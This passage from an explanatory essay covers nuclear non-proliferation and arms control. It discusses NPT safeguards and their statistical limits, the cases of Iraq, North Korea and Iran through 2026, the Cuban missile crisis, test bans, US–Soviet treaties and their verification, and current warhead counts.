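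Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline.

Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must explain its reasons to the other members and the Security Council, but does not need their agreement. A country could therefore build an enrichment plant under inspection, learn to run it, and then withdraw to make bombs.

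In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. According to *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Article VI*, 191 states have joined, more than have joined any other arms-limitation agreement. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined.

### From declaration to the Security Council

Safeguards are the accounting, surveillance and inspection by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. A country first declares what nuclear material it holds and gives the IAEA the design of each plant, which inspectors compare with the actual building. The full procedures apply only once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so they exclude mines and ore mills. Ehinger and Johnson (2009) recall in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* that countries once did not have to send a plant's design until six months before it started up. By then it was too late to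 build in the inspectors' instruments.

The next step is a material balance, which *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) compares to an audit. The operator starts with the stock at the beginning of a period, adds what came in and subtracts what went out. Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. It should have 120 kg left. If the operator measures only 117 kg, the other 3 kg is "material unaccounted for". It may be stuck in the pipes or lost in the waste, the measurements may be wrong, or somebody may have taken it.

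Seals and cameras reduce how much inspectors have to measure. An intact seal on a container shows that nobody has opened it since the last visit, and cameras over a storage pond record whether anyone has moved the spent fuel. Inspectors visit to count items, weigh containers, check the seals and take samples, which they send to IAEA laboratories. A country can reject any individual inspector, and in the late 1970s Iraq reportedly accepted only Soviet and Hungarian ones.

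If inspectors find a violation, the IAEA's director general reports it to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries and no veto. The Board can formally find the country in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. The agency can do little more than withdraw its help. Only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and each of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto them, an arrangement Bernard Baruch had tried to prevent.

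The IAEA measures its task in significant quantities. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a country could make one bomb, allowing for losses in processing. The table gives the detection goals from Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
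| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg, or about two fuel assemblies from a common type of power reactor | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The times are shorter for material that needs less processing before it can be used in a bomb. The quantities are planning figures, not physical limits. The Nagasaki bomb, for example, held only 6.2 kg of plutonium.

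### The limits of measurement

Material balances work well at an ordinary power reactor, where inspectors can count the fuel assemblies, but much less well at a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder. The largest of these are reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel in acid to extract the plutonium.

Suppose such a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 percent. The standard deviation of its annual balance, a measure of the typical error, is 80 kg. Even if nobody takes any plutonium, the balance will often be off by tens of kilograms.

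The IAEA's advisers recommended a false alarm probability of no more than 5 percent and a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a real diversion. If measurement errors follow the usual bell curve, a plant that has lost nothing will still appear to have lost more than 1.65 standard deviations (132 kg) 5 percent of the time, so inspectors would set the alarm there. To trigger that alarm 95 percent of the time, a real loss would have to be another 1.65 standard deviations larger, or about 264 kg in all, which is 33 significant quantities. If someone took 8 kg, or one significant quantity, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5 percent to about 6 percent.

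The example is close to a real case. In 1990 Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the same formula to the plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho and got 246 kg. The IAEA accepted that it could not meet its own goal at such plants. For some years it used a looser standard based on what instruments could measure, then dropped that too. Lyman suspects that dropping it helped hide how poor the accounting was.

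Setting the alarm threshold lower would catch more diversions but also cause more false alarms, which interrupt production and which operators may start to ignore. Balancing the books more often is a better idea, but doing it weekly would leave no time for production, because cleaning out and measuring a large plant takes about a week, as Kuperman and colleagues point out. Weekly balancing would lower the threshold of 3.3 standard deviations to about 5 kg, since the example plant would handle only about 154 kg in that time. But a thief who took 150 grams a week would stay well below that threshold and have enough for a bomb in about a year.

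Inspectors therefore need evidence other than the annual balance. They use instruments to estimate how much plutonium is in the tanks while the plant is running, and look for a steady drift over many readings. They also try to show that nobody could have removed the material unseen. At Rokkasho, IAEA staff checked the design during construction and helped calibrate nearly a hundred tanks. They laser-scanned the pipework so they could check for later changes, and the project's advisers recommended an on-site laboratory. The checks revealed an unintentional design flaw. Metal sheaths in the tank where operators first measure the dissolved fuel were trapping air bubbles and causing false readings, and the operator had to cut them away at great cost.

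These measures make a theft much harder, but cameras and seals cannot cover all the pipes, valves and pumps. Working plants have a poor record of accounting for their plutonium. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994, six years after the factory opened. Most of it turned out to be powder stuck inside the equipment, and the operator spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing that equipment. In 2003 Japan admitted that a nearby reprocessing plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium over its lifetime than reactor operators thought they had sent. A few months later it explained away all but 59 kg.

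In 2005, staff at Thorp, a British nuclear plant, found that a broken pipe had been leaking for about nine months. The spilled liquid contained an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. The plant's nuclear material accountants took eight months to notice the problem, though they did so before its safety staff.

Inspectors never showed that any of this plutonium had gone into a weapon. But the IAEA hopes to detect a loss within a month, and each of these discrepancies took months or years to explain. This weakness matters most in the relatively few countries that have such plants.

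### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq showed a different weakness, which was that inspectors could miss a secret enrichment programme. It had joined the NPT in 1969, and the IAEA had never reported a violation there. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to accept far more intrusive inspections by teams that could use foreign intelligence, and these teams found the programme. The discovery also led suppliers to tighten their export controls.

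Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. They went to the buildings Iraq had declared and had no routine right to look in the others. Iraq also put undeclared uranium into an inspected research reactor and extracted about 3 grams of plutonium from that uranium. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash plan to extract the highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel and make a bomb before inspectors noticed, but the war stopped the plan.

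The consultants of 1946 had warned that inspectors would not know where to look for a hidden plant. The IAEA addressed this problem with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its Board approved in 1997. A country that accepts it must tell the IAEA about its uranium mines, nuclear research, centrifuge manufacture and imports of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, sometimes at two hours' notice, and can ask to see other places. They can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory, which can identify tiny particles of enriched uranium. Inspectors first used this method in Iraq.

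The protocol is voluntary. The IAEA has counted 136 states with the protocol in force, more than two thirds of those with safeguards agreements. It also says its funding has not kept up with the demand for inspections. If the agency concludes that a country has no hidden nuclear activities, it can relax its checks at declared plants there. By the end of 2021, 69 non-nuclear-weapon states were under this lighter regime, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

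Kuperman and colleagues think this is a poor trade because it relies on the IAEA to find every hidden plant in a country. Lyman notes that the agency's head of safeguards had conceded that the protocol could not guarantee this. The lighter regime is reasonable for a country with only power reactors, but harder to defend for one with a large plutonium plant, where the ordinary accounting is already weak.

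Thorough inspection can also threaten legitimate secrets. In 2004, Brazil hid much of its enrichment plant at Resende from inspectors behind walls and coverings to protect its technology. The two sides agreed on access later that year.

### North Korea leaves the treaty

Inspectors found North Korea's violation early, but the discovery made little difference. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and accepted inspections in 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but samples from its laboratory showed that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites where it suspected North Korea had stored waste from the separation, and North Korea refused. In March it announced it would leave the treaty.

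The IAEA's Board reported the case to the Security Council, which only called on North Korea to cooperate. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty one day before it was due to take effect. Under a deal with the United States in October 1994, it froze its plutonium plants in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

The deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Many members disputed this, and the membership has never formally settled whether North Korea is still a party. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006.

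Better instruments would not have prevented North Korea's first nuclear test, because the treaty's other members had learned of the violation more than thirteen years earlier. They could not agree on a response strong enough to stop the programme. China did not want North Korea to collapse, and a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery fire.

### Iran, 2002 to 2026

In August 2002, an exiled opposition group publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors then learned that Iran had hidden nuclear work from them for about 18 years. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council began imposing sanctions in December 2006.

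In July 2015 Iran signed an agreement with the five nuclear-weapon states and Germany. It agreed to limit enrichment to 3.67 percent and its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kg, and it removed about two thirds of its installed centrifuges. Inspectors could also monitor its uranium mills and the workshops that made centrifuge parts. A hidden plant would need this supply chain, and ordinary safeguards don't cover it. In return, governments lifted many of their sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would now need about a year to produce material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

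The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and soon started enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of this material, which contained enough uranium-235 for about ten bombs by the IAEA's planning figure.

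On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. The IAEA planned to inspect the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the attack, and the two countries destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that nuclear sites were hit again in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

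By November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. They did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran had not told them what had happened to its highly enriched uranium. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

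On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, who had found no technical reason to keep inspectors out. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the interruption blamed the victim rather than the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV.

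Najafi had a point about how the interruption began, since the bombing prevented an inspection that Iran had agreed to. That does not explain why Iran still would not account for the uranium seventeen months later. The attacks clearly reduced Iran's capacity to enrich, but they also left the inspectors not knowing where the material was. A country needs only a small hidden centrifuge plant to enrich uranium from 60 percent to weapons grade.

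### Did the treaty slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them: the five nuclear-weapon states, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. No country has carried out its first nuclear test while undisputedly a member of the NPT.

The comparison overstates the treaty's effect. Kennedy was trying to win support for a test ban, and he predicted what would happen if governments did nothing. The NPT took effect only in 1970. Countries such as West Germany, Sweden and South Korea had other reasons not to build nuclear weapons, including cost, American protection and American pressure.

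South Africa and Ukraine gave up weapons they already had. South Africa secretly built six uranium bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the NPT in July 1991. The treaty probably did not cause the decision, since the government no longer faced Cuban troops in Angola and was preparing to end white rule. But it gave South Africa a recognised way to prove that it had dismantled the bombs.

Checking that South Africa had declared all its nuclear material was hard, even with the government's full cooperation. IAEA inspectors had to reconstruct almost 15 years of uranium enrichment. The plant's operators had not recorded how much uranium-235 remained in their waste, and the plant had shut down repeatedly, once for two years. The inspectors eventually concluded that South Africa's figures were probably correct.

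Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In 1994 it joined the NPT and agreed to send the warheads to Russia, in exchange for reactor fuel, money and a promise by Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. The last warheads left in 1996. The treaty helped by making normal relations with the West depend on Ukraine giving up the weapons. Russia broke its promise when it seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022, which makes it harder to persuade another country to accept similar assurances.

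Statistical studies can compare many more countries, but they have a selection problem. A government that never wanted a bomb gives up nothing by joining, so members would be less likely than non-members to pursue one even if the treaty had no effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to account for this by using countries' records on other treaties to estimate how inclined each was to make such commitments. They still found that NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

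Their method reduces selection bias but cannot remove it, because a leader who signs many agreements on trade and human rights may still want nuclear weapons, and one who signs few may not. Selection can also work in the other direction. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all joined the treaty and then worked on weapons, and membership helped them look innocent. Counting them as members makes the treaty seem less effective than it may have been for everyone else.

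The treaty most likely had a moderate effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. It gave undecided governments a reason to forgo them, since their neighbours were making the same promise and inspectors might expose anyone who cheated. It did much less to restrain a few governments that were determined to build them.

### Unequal obligations and the 2026 review conference

Many countries resent that the treaty lets five members keep weapons it forbids to all the others. India's governments have cited this inequality as a reason not to join. The five nuclear-weapon states also do not have to accept safeguards, though each has voluntarily offered some civilian sites from which the IAEA can choose which to inspect. The five point out that Article VI sets no date for disarmament. Critics reply that the other members accepted the treaty, and its indefinite extension in 1995, on the understanding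 that disarmament would follow. In 2017 a group of countries without nuclear weapons negotiated a separate treaty that bans the weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

The NPT is hard to amend. An amendment takes effect only if a majority of members ratify it, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member then on the IAEA's Board, and it binds only the countries that ratify it. Members mainly press complaints at the review conference, usually held every five years, where they try to agree on a final document by consensus.

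The NPT Review Conference held in New York in April and May 2026 failed to produce a final document. On 22 May, after four weeks, its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided that the eight-page draft lacked consensus and did not put it forward. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important reason was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats said that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected plants.

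This was the third failure in a row. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes each of the three deadlocks to a single regional dispute and argues that the conferences should not focus on such disputes. But Viet said members had difficulties with more than one section of the draft. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Removing the sentence on Iran might therefore have produced a document in May, but it would not have settled the older disagreement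 over who has to give up what.

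## How nuclear rivals reduced the danger: crisis links, test bans and arms limits

The NPT leaves the countries that already have nuclear weapons to negotiate limits among themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union began doing so in earnest in 1963, five years before the treaty opened for signature and a few months after they came close to war over Cuba.

### The Cuban missile crisis

On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed launch sites in Cuba for Soviet missiles that could reach Washington. President Kennedy's advisers considered bombing the sites and invading the island. On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade instead and demanded that the missiles leave. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed six days later. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

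By the end both leaders were looking for a way out, but neither fully controlled his own forces. On 27 October a Soviet battery in Cuba shot down an American plane without asking Moscow, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The same day American warships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. One crew member later said that the captain wanted to fire it and that another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him down. The Americans also did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had about a hundred short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion.

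Messages travelled slowly as well. Washington needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode Khrushchev's first offer of a settlement, and a second letter with tougher terms arrived before Kennedy had answered. To save time, Khrushchev announced his final acceptance on Moscow radio.

### The hotline and the locks

In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. It opened on 30 August and carried typed text, because officials feared that leaders talking by telephone would misunderstand each other or answer too quickly. The line cut the delay in sending messages from hours to minutes, though it could not ensure that leaders told the truth. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, President Johnson used it to explain why American warships were moving in the Mediterranean.

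Locks on the weapons dealt with a different danger, that somebody might use one without orders. Kennedy had ordered the first locks in June 1962, four months before the crisis, for American weapons based with NATO allies. Members of Congress touring European bases had found American bombs on allied aircraft guarded by a single American sentry. The lock, called a permissive action link, keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters a code. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts.

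A country gains from locking its own weapons whatever its rival does, so neither side needed a treaty or an inspector to install locks. The obstacle was military commanders' worry that the codes might not reach them in time. Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the 1970s, said that the US Air Force had set the unlock codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid slowing a launch. The air force denied it. American missile submarines had no such locks until the 1990s. Locks also cannot stop a launch that a president has ordered, even by mistake.

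### Three inspections or seven

The two countries and Britain had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests since 1958. By early 1963, Khrushchev had offered to allow three inspections a year at sites of suspicious tremors under a complete ban, and Washington was asking for seven, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on verifying limits on AI. They also disagreed about procedures and wording. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, and Daley points out that no seismologist had produced either.

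Only underground tests were hard to identify from a distance. An explosion in the air releases radioactive dust that the wind carries away, and American aircraft had detected the first Soviet test in 1949 by picking up such dust. Rock traps the debris from an underground explosion, so a distant observer can detect only the shock waves. In 1963 seismologists could not always distinguish these from those of a small earthquake. To be certain, inspectors would have had to visit the site and look for radioactivity.

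Both governments knew that inspections could also expose military secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, quote a 1951 CIA report that concluded that more thorough inspections would uncover more Soviet secrets but also expose more American ones. The Soviet Union argued that compulsory inspections of test sites would amount to espionage. According to evidence Coe and Vaynman gathered, a 1963 American government paper concluded that Moscow worried mainly about inspectors collecting targets for an attack on Soviet forces. Ideology does not explain the Soviet refusal well, because in 1959 the Soviet Union had accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to lose.

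In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. Like the ban on hydrogen bomb tests that Vannevar Bush and his colleagues had proposed in 1952, it needed no inspectors. The treaty ended most radioactive fallout, though France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. It did little to slow weapons development. The United States exploded more bombs after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground.

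In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, so each had to measure the other's explosions as well as detect them. The US Senate had still not approved the treaty under President Reagan, amid arguments over Soviet cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* Much of the dispute arose because the hard rock at the main Soviet site carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so formulas based on Nevada made Soviet bombs look bigger than they were. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

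The UN General Assembly adopted a complete ban on nuclear test explosions in September 1996. Kommersant reports that 179 countries have ratified it, but it has no legal force until all of 44 named countries do so. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The major powers have kept a voluntary moratorium since the 1990s. Only North Korea has openly carried out nuclear explosions this century.

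### What the arms treaties limited

Later agreements dealt with the weapons themselves, or more exactly with the missiles and aircraft that carry them.

| Treaty | What it limited | How each side checked | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles, frozen for five years at the number built or under construction, with some room to replace old ones | Satellites | Ran out in 1977 |
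| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles: two sites each, later one, with 100 interceptors per site | Satellites | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors at bases, at the destruction of missiles and outside one factory in each country | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
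| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, by agreed counting rules | Satellites, exchanges of data, inspections | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Satellites, exchanges of data, up to 18 inspections a year | Expired in February 2026 |

Missile defences, which the ABM Treaty limited, could make both superpowers less safe. Each relied on being able to hit back after an attack. If one built a good defence, the other would fear losing that ability and build more missiles to get through. In a crisis, the defended side might also be tempted to strike first. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have usually served several aims at once, and that supporters of the ABM Treaty used it to pursue disarmament, stability and military advantage. People with different goals could therefore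 support it.

SALT I froze launchers but not warheads, a serious gap because engineers were learning to put several warheads on one missile, each with its own target. Satellites of the time could photograph silos but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. The two arsenals went on growing for another fourteen years.

### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals rarely agree on arms limits, even when limits would save both sides money, because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see things that would help their own government in a war. A deal must therefore let each country check the other's compliance without making the inspected country too vulnerable. Fear of cheating alone cannot explain why agreements are so rare, they argue, because a country could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors go everywhere.

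A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how the two requirements conflict. Suppose that secretly arming costs a country 2 units a year and has a 10 percent chance of working, which would leave the country 100 units better off than if the deal had collapsed. A year of cheating is then worth 0.1 × 100 − 2, or 8 units on average. Suppose also that the deal saves the two countries 20 units by avoiding an arms race, and that the watching country can offer all 20 as a reward for compliance. A cheat loses the reward if the attempt works, because the new weapons reveal the cheating, or if the watchers catch a failed attempt. If they catch a failed attempt with probability *d*, the expected loss is 20 × (0.1 + 0.9*d*).

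With satellites alone, *d* might be 20 percent. The expected loss would then be 5.6 units, less than the gain of 8, so cheating would be worthwhile. If inspectors raise *d* to 50 percent, the expected loss is 11 and cheating is no longer worthwhile. The break-even point is 33 percent, well short of certainty.

Suppose the inspectors also learn military secrets worth 3 units to their government. That government will keep the deal only if it gets at least 3 of the 20 units, which leaves 17 for the reward. The expected loss from cheating is then 17 × 0.55, or about 9.4, and the deal holds. If the secrets are worth 10 units, the expected loss falls to 5.5 and the deal fails. Cutting back the inspections would protect some secrets, but it would also lower *d*.

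A limit of a hundred weapons should need less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter far more when the other side has none. A ban on producing fissile material should be easier to check than a ban on assembling bombs from it, since production takes a few large, slow plants, while assembly could happen quickly at any of many military bases.

Iraq after the 1991 war is their starkest example of failure. By 1996 it had suspended its banned weapons programmes, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. The Office was responsible for both hiding weapons work and protecting Saddam, and the CIA, which was supporting plots against him, had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Washington took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened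 without the trade-off. That is a strong claim, since the American government had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone, but the trade-off does explain why Iraq kept obstructing inspectors after suspending its weapons programmes.

### Testing the model on SALT I and INF

Coe and Vaynman compare SALT I with a similar American proposal of 1964 to freeze both sides' long-range missiles and bombers. The earlier talks failed, but the later ones succeeded because, in their account, satellites had by then become good enough for each side to count the other's launchers from orbit. Neither side had to admit inspectors, so the trade-off never arose.

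The missiles covered by the INF Treaty were small and carried on trucks, which could move at night and evade satellites, so inspectors were necessary. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, and Moscow refused. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have visited factories working on stealth aircraft and radar. The CIA even recommended doing without inspections.

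The second round produced a narrower scheme, with permanent monitoring at one factory. The Soviet factory also made a permitted long-range missile that looked much like a banned one. American engineers devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was the banned type without revealing the permitted one's design. Soviet political leaders decided that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries signed the treaty in December 1987 and had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by the middle of 1991.

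Both cases fit the model, but SALT I fits it more convincingly. Better satellites were a technical change that anyone could observe. In the INF case, the decisive change was partly in how risky Soviet leaders believed inspections to be, and it came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power and began improving relations with the West on many fronts. A leader who wants an agreement for other reasons may well decide that inspections are safe. Officials can also use verification as a pretext. Coe and Vaynman themselves note that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted, confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame.

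### Counting warheads under START

START I and New START extended on-site inspection to long-range weapons. START I assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, so inspectors had to look more closely. They picked a missile at a base, and its crew opened the nose and covered the objects inside so that the inspectors could count them without seeing the shape of a warhead. Bombers didn't need such a close count, because the treaty counted each one as a single warhead however many it could carry. Twice a year the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, bombers and bases, and they notified each other whenever a weapon moved or changed status.

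Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed when the treaty expired almost six years later. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency arrangements in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine.

### The cuts of 1991 and the clean-up

The quickest reductions came without a treaty. In August 1991 a failed coup in Moscow raised doubts about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from ground forces and ships worldwide, destroy many of them and take its bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later.

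The drawback of moving quickly was that neither side promised to let the other check its compliance. No treaty has limited short-range warheads, and outsiders still have to estimate how many Russia kept. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) put the figure at about 1,800 in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a count that the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date.

Congress also began paying to dismantle Soviet weapons, under a programme that Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar proposed in 1991, later known as Cooperative Threat Reduction. The money paid for cutting up missiles, submarines and bombers, and for better guards and fences at storage sites. By the Pentagon's count, the programme deactivated more than 7,600 strategic warheads. Under a separate 1993 deal, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 20,000 bombs, and sold it as fuel for American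 power stations. According to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), many people who had championed binding treaties decided during the 1990s that such projects and voluntary openness could reduce the danger faster.

This help depended on an unusual situation. Russia was short of money and on good terms with Washington, and both governments feared that thieves or terrorists would get hold of the material. As relations worsened, Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013.

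### How many warheads remain

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 and had fallen by 83 percent, to about 12,187, at the beginning of 2026. The table uses estimates by Kristensen and colleagues, and separates warheads that armed forces could use from retired ones awaiting dismantlement.

| Country | Usable | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
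| United States | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 0 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 0 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 0 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| World | 9,745 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

The total number of warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are taking apart warheads they retired earlier. The number of usable warheads has risen by 473 since its low of 9,272 in 2017, according to Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, expect that new warheads may soon outnumber those dismantled each year, which would make the total rise too. They count 4,012 warheads deployed on missiles or at air bases, more than 2,100 of them on high alert.

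Dismantling a warhead does not get rid of its plutonium. The United States stores roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from old warheads at a plant in Texas.

### Treaties or the end of the Cold War?

The superpowers scrapped tens of thousands of warheads mainly because they no longer expected to fight each other and because Russia could not afford to keep so many. Government officials often credit arms control agreements with the fall from 70,300 warheads, but Kristensen and colleagues object that most of it happened in the 1990s, long before New START. The treaty texts support their objection, since SALT I, INF, START I and New START required the two sides to limit or destroy launchers and missiles, but none required them to destroy warheads.

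Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty during the Cold War, two years before the Berlin Wall fell. The Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States and to admit inspectors, which it had resisted for decades. Both militaries later used their experience with those inspections in START. An analysis in War on the Rocks concludes from a wider set of cases that rivals can agree on arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones. The 1963 test ban is another example, coming less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

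The end of the Cold War is probably the main reason so many warheads were destroyed. The treaties contributed more by making each side's forces predictable. The ABM Treaty restrained a race in missile defences for thirty years, and under START and New START planners did not have to assume the worst about how many missiles the other side had. But the number of usable warheads began rising in 2017, while New START inspections were still taking place, because the treaty limited only the deployed long-range weapons of two countries.

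### After New START

New START could be extended only once, and the United States and Russia had done so in 2021, so keeping its limits after February 2026 required a new promise. Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing the central limits while the two countries negotiated a successor. Donald Trump turned him down, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new kind of arms control that includes China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Perry World House says the arrangement was not renewed mainly because of Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's build-up.

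By August the Russian government saw no point in making further offers, according to a source who spoke to Kommersant. In September its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called talks "long overdue", as reported in The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026). Trump was then pressing for three-way talks. He met Xi Jinping and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it. Putin said their declaration contained no ambitious goals.

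China has long refused formal talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia, Reuters notes. In Shenzhen, Xi called for a ban on all nuclear weapons, according to *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026). But China's stockpile grew from about 600 to 620 warheads during 2025, and the Pentagon believes it has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos. American officials expect China to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030.

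A three-way limit would also be harder to design than the old two-way ones. If the United States insisted on as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insisted on as many as the United States, both could be satisfied only if China had none. Compliance would be harder to check too, because China keeps most of its warheads in storage, away from their missiles. Counting silos from space would reveal little about its warheads, and inspecting the stores would expose some of its best-kept secrets. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pressing Beijing in October for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. The Arms Control Association wants a simpler first step, in which all five nuclear-weapon states would freeze the size of their forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers.

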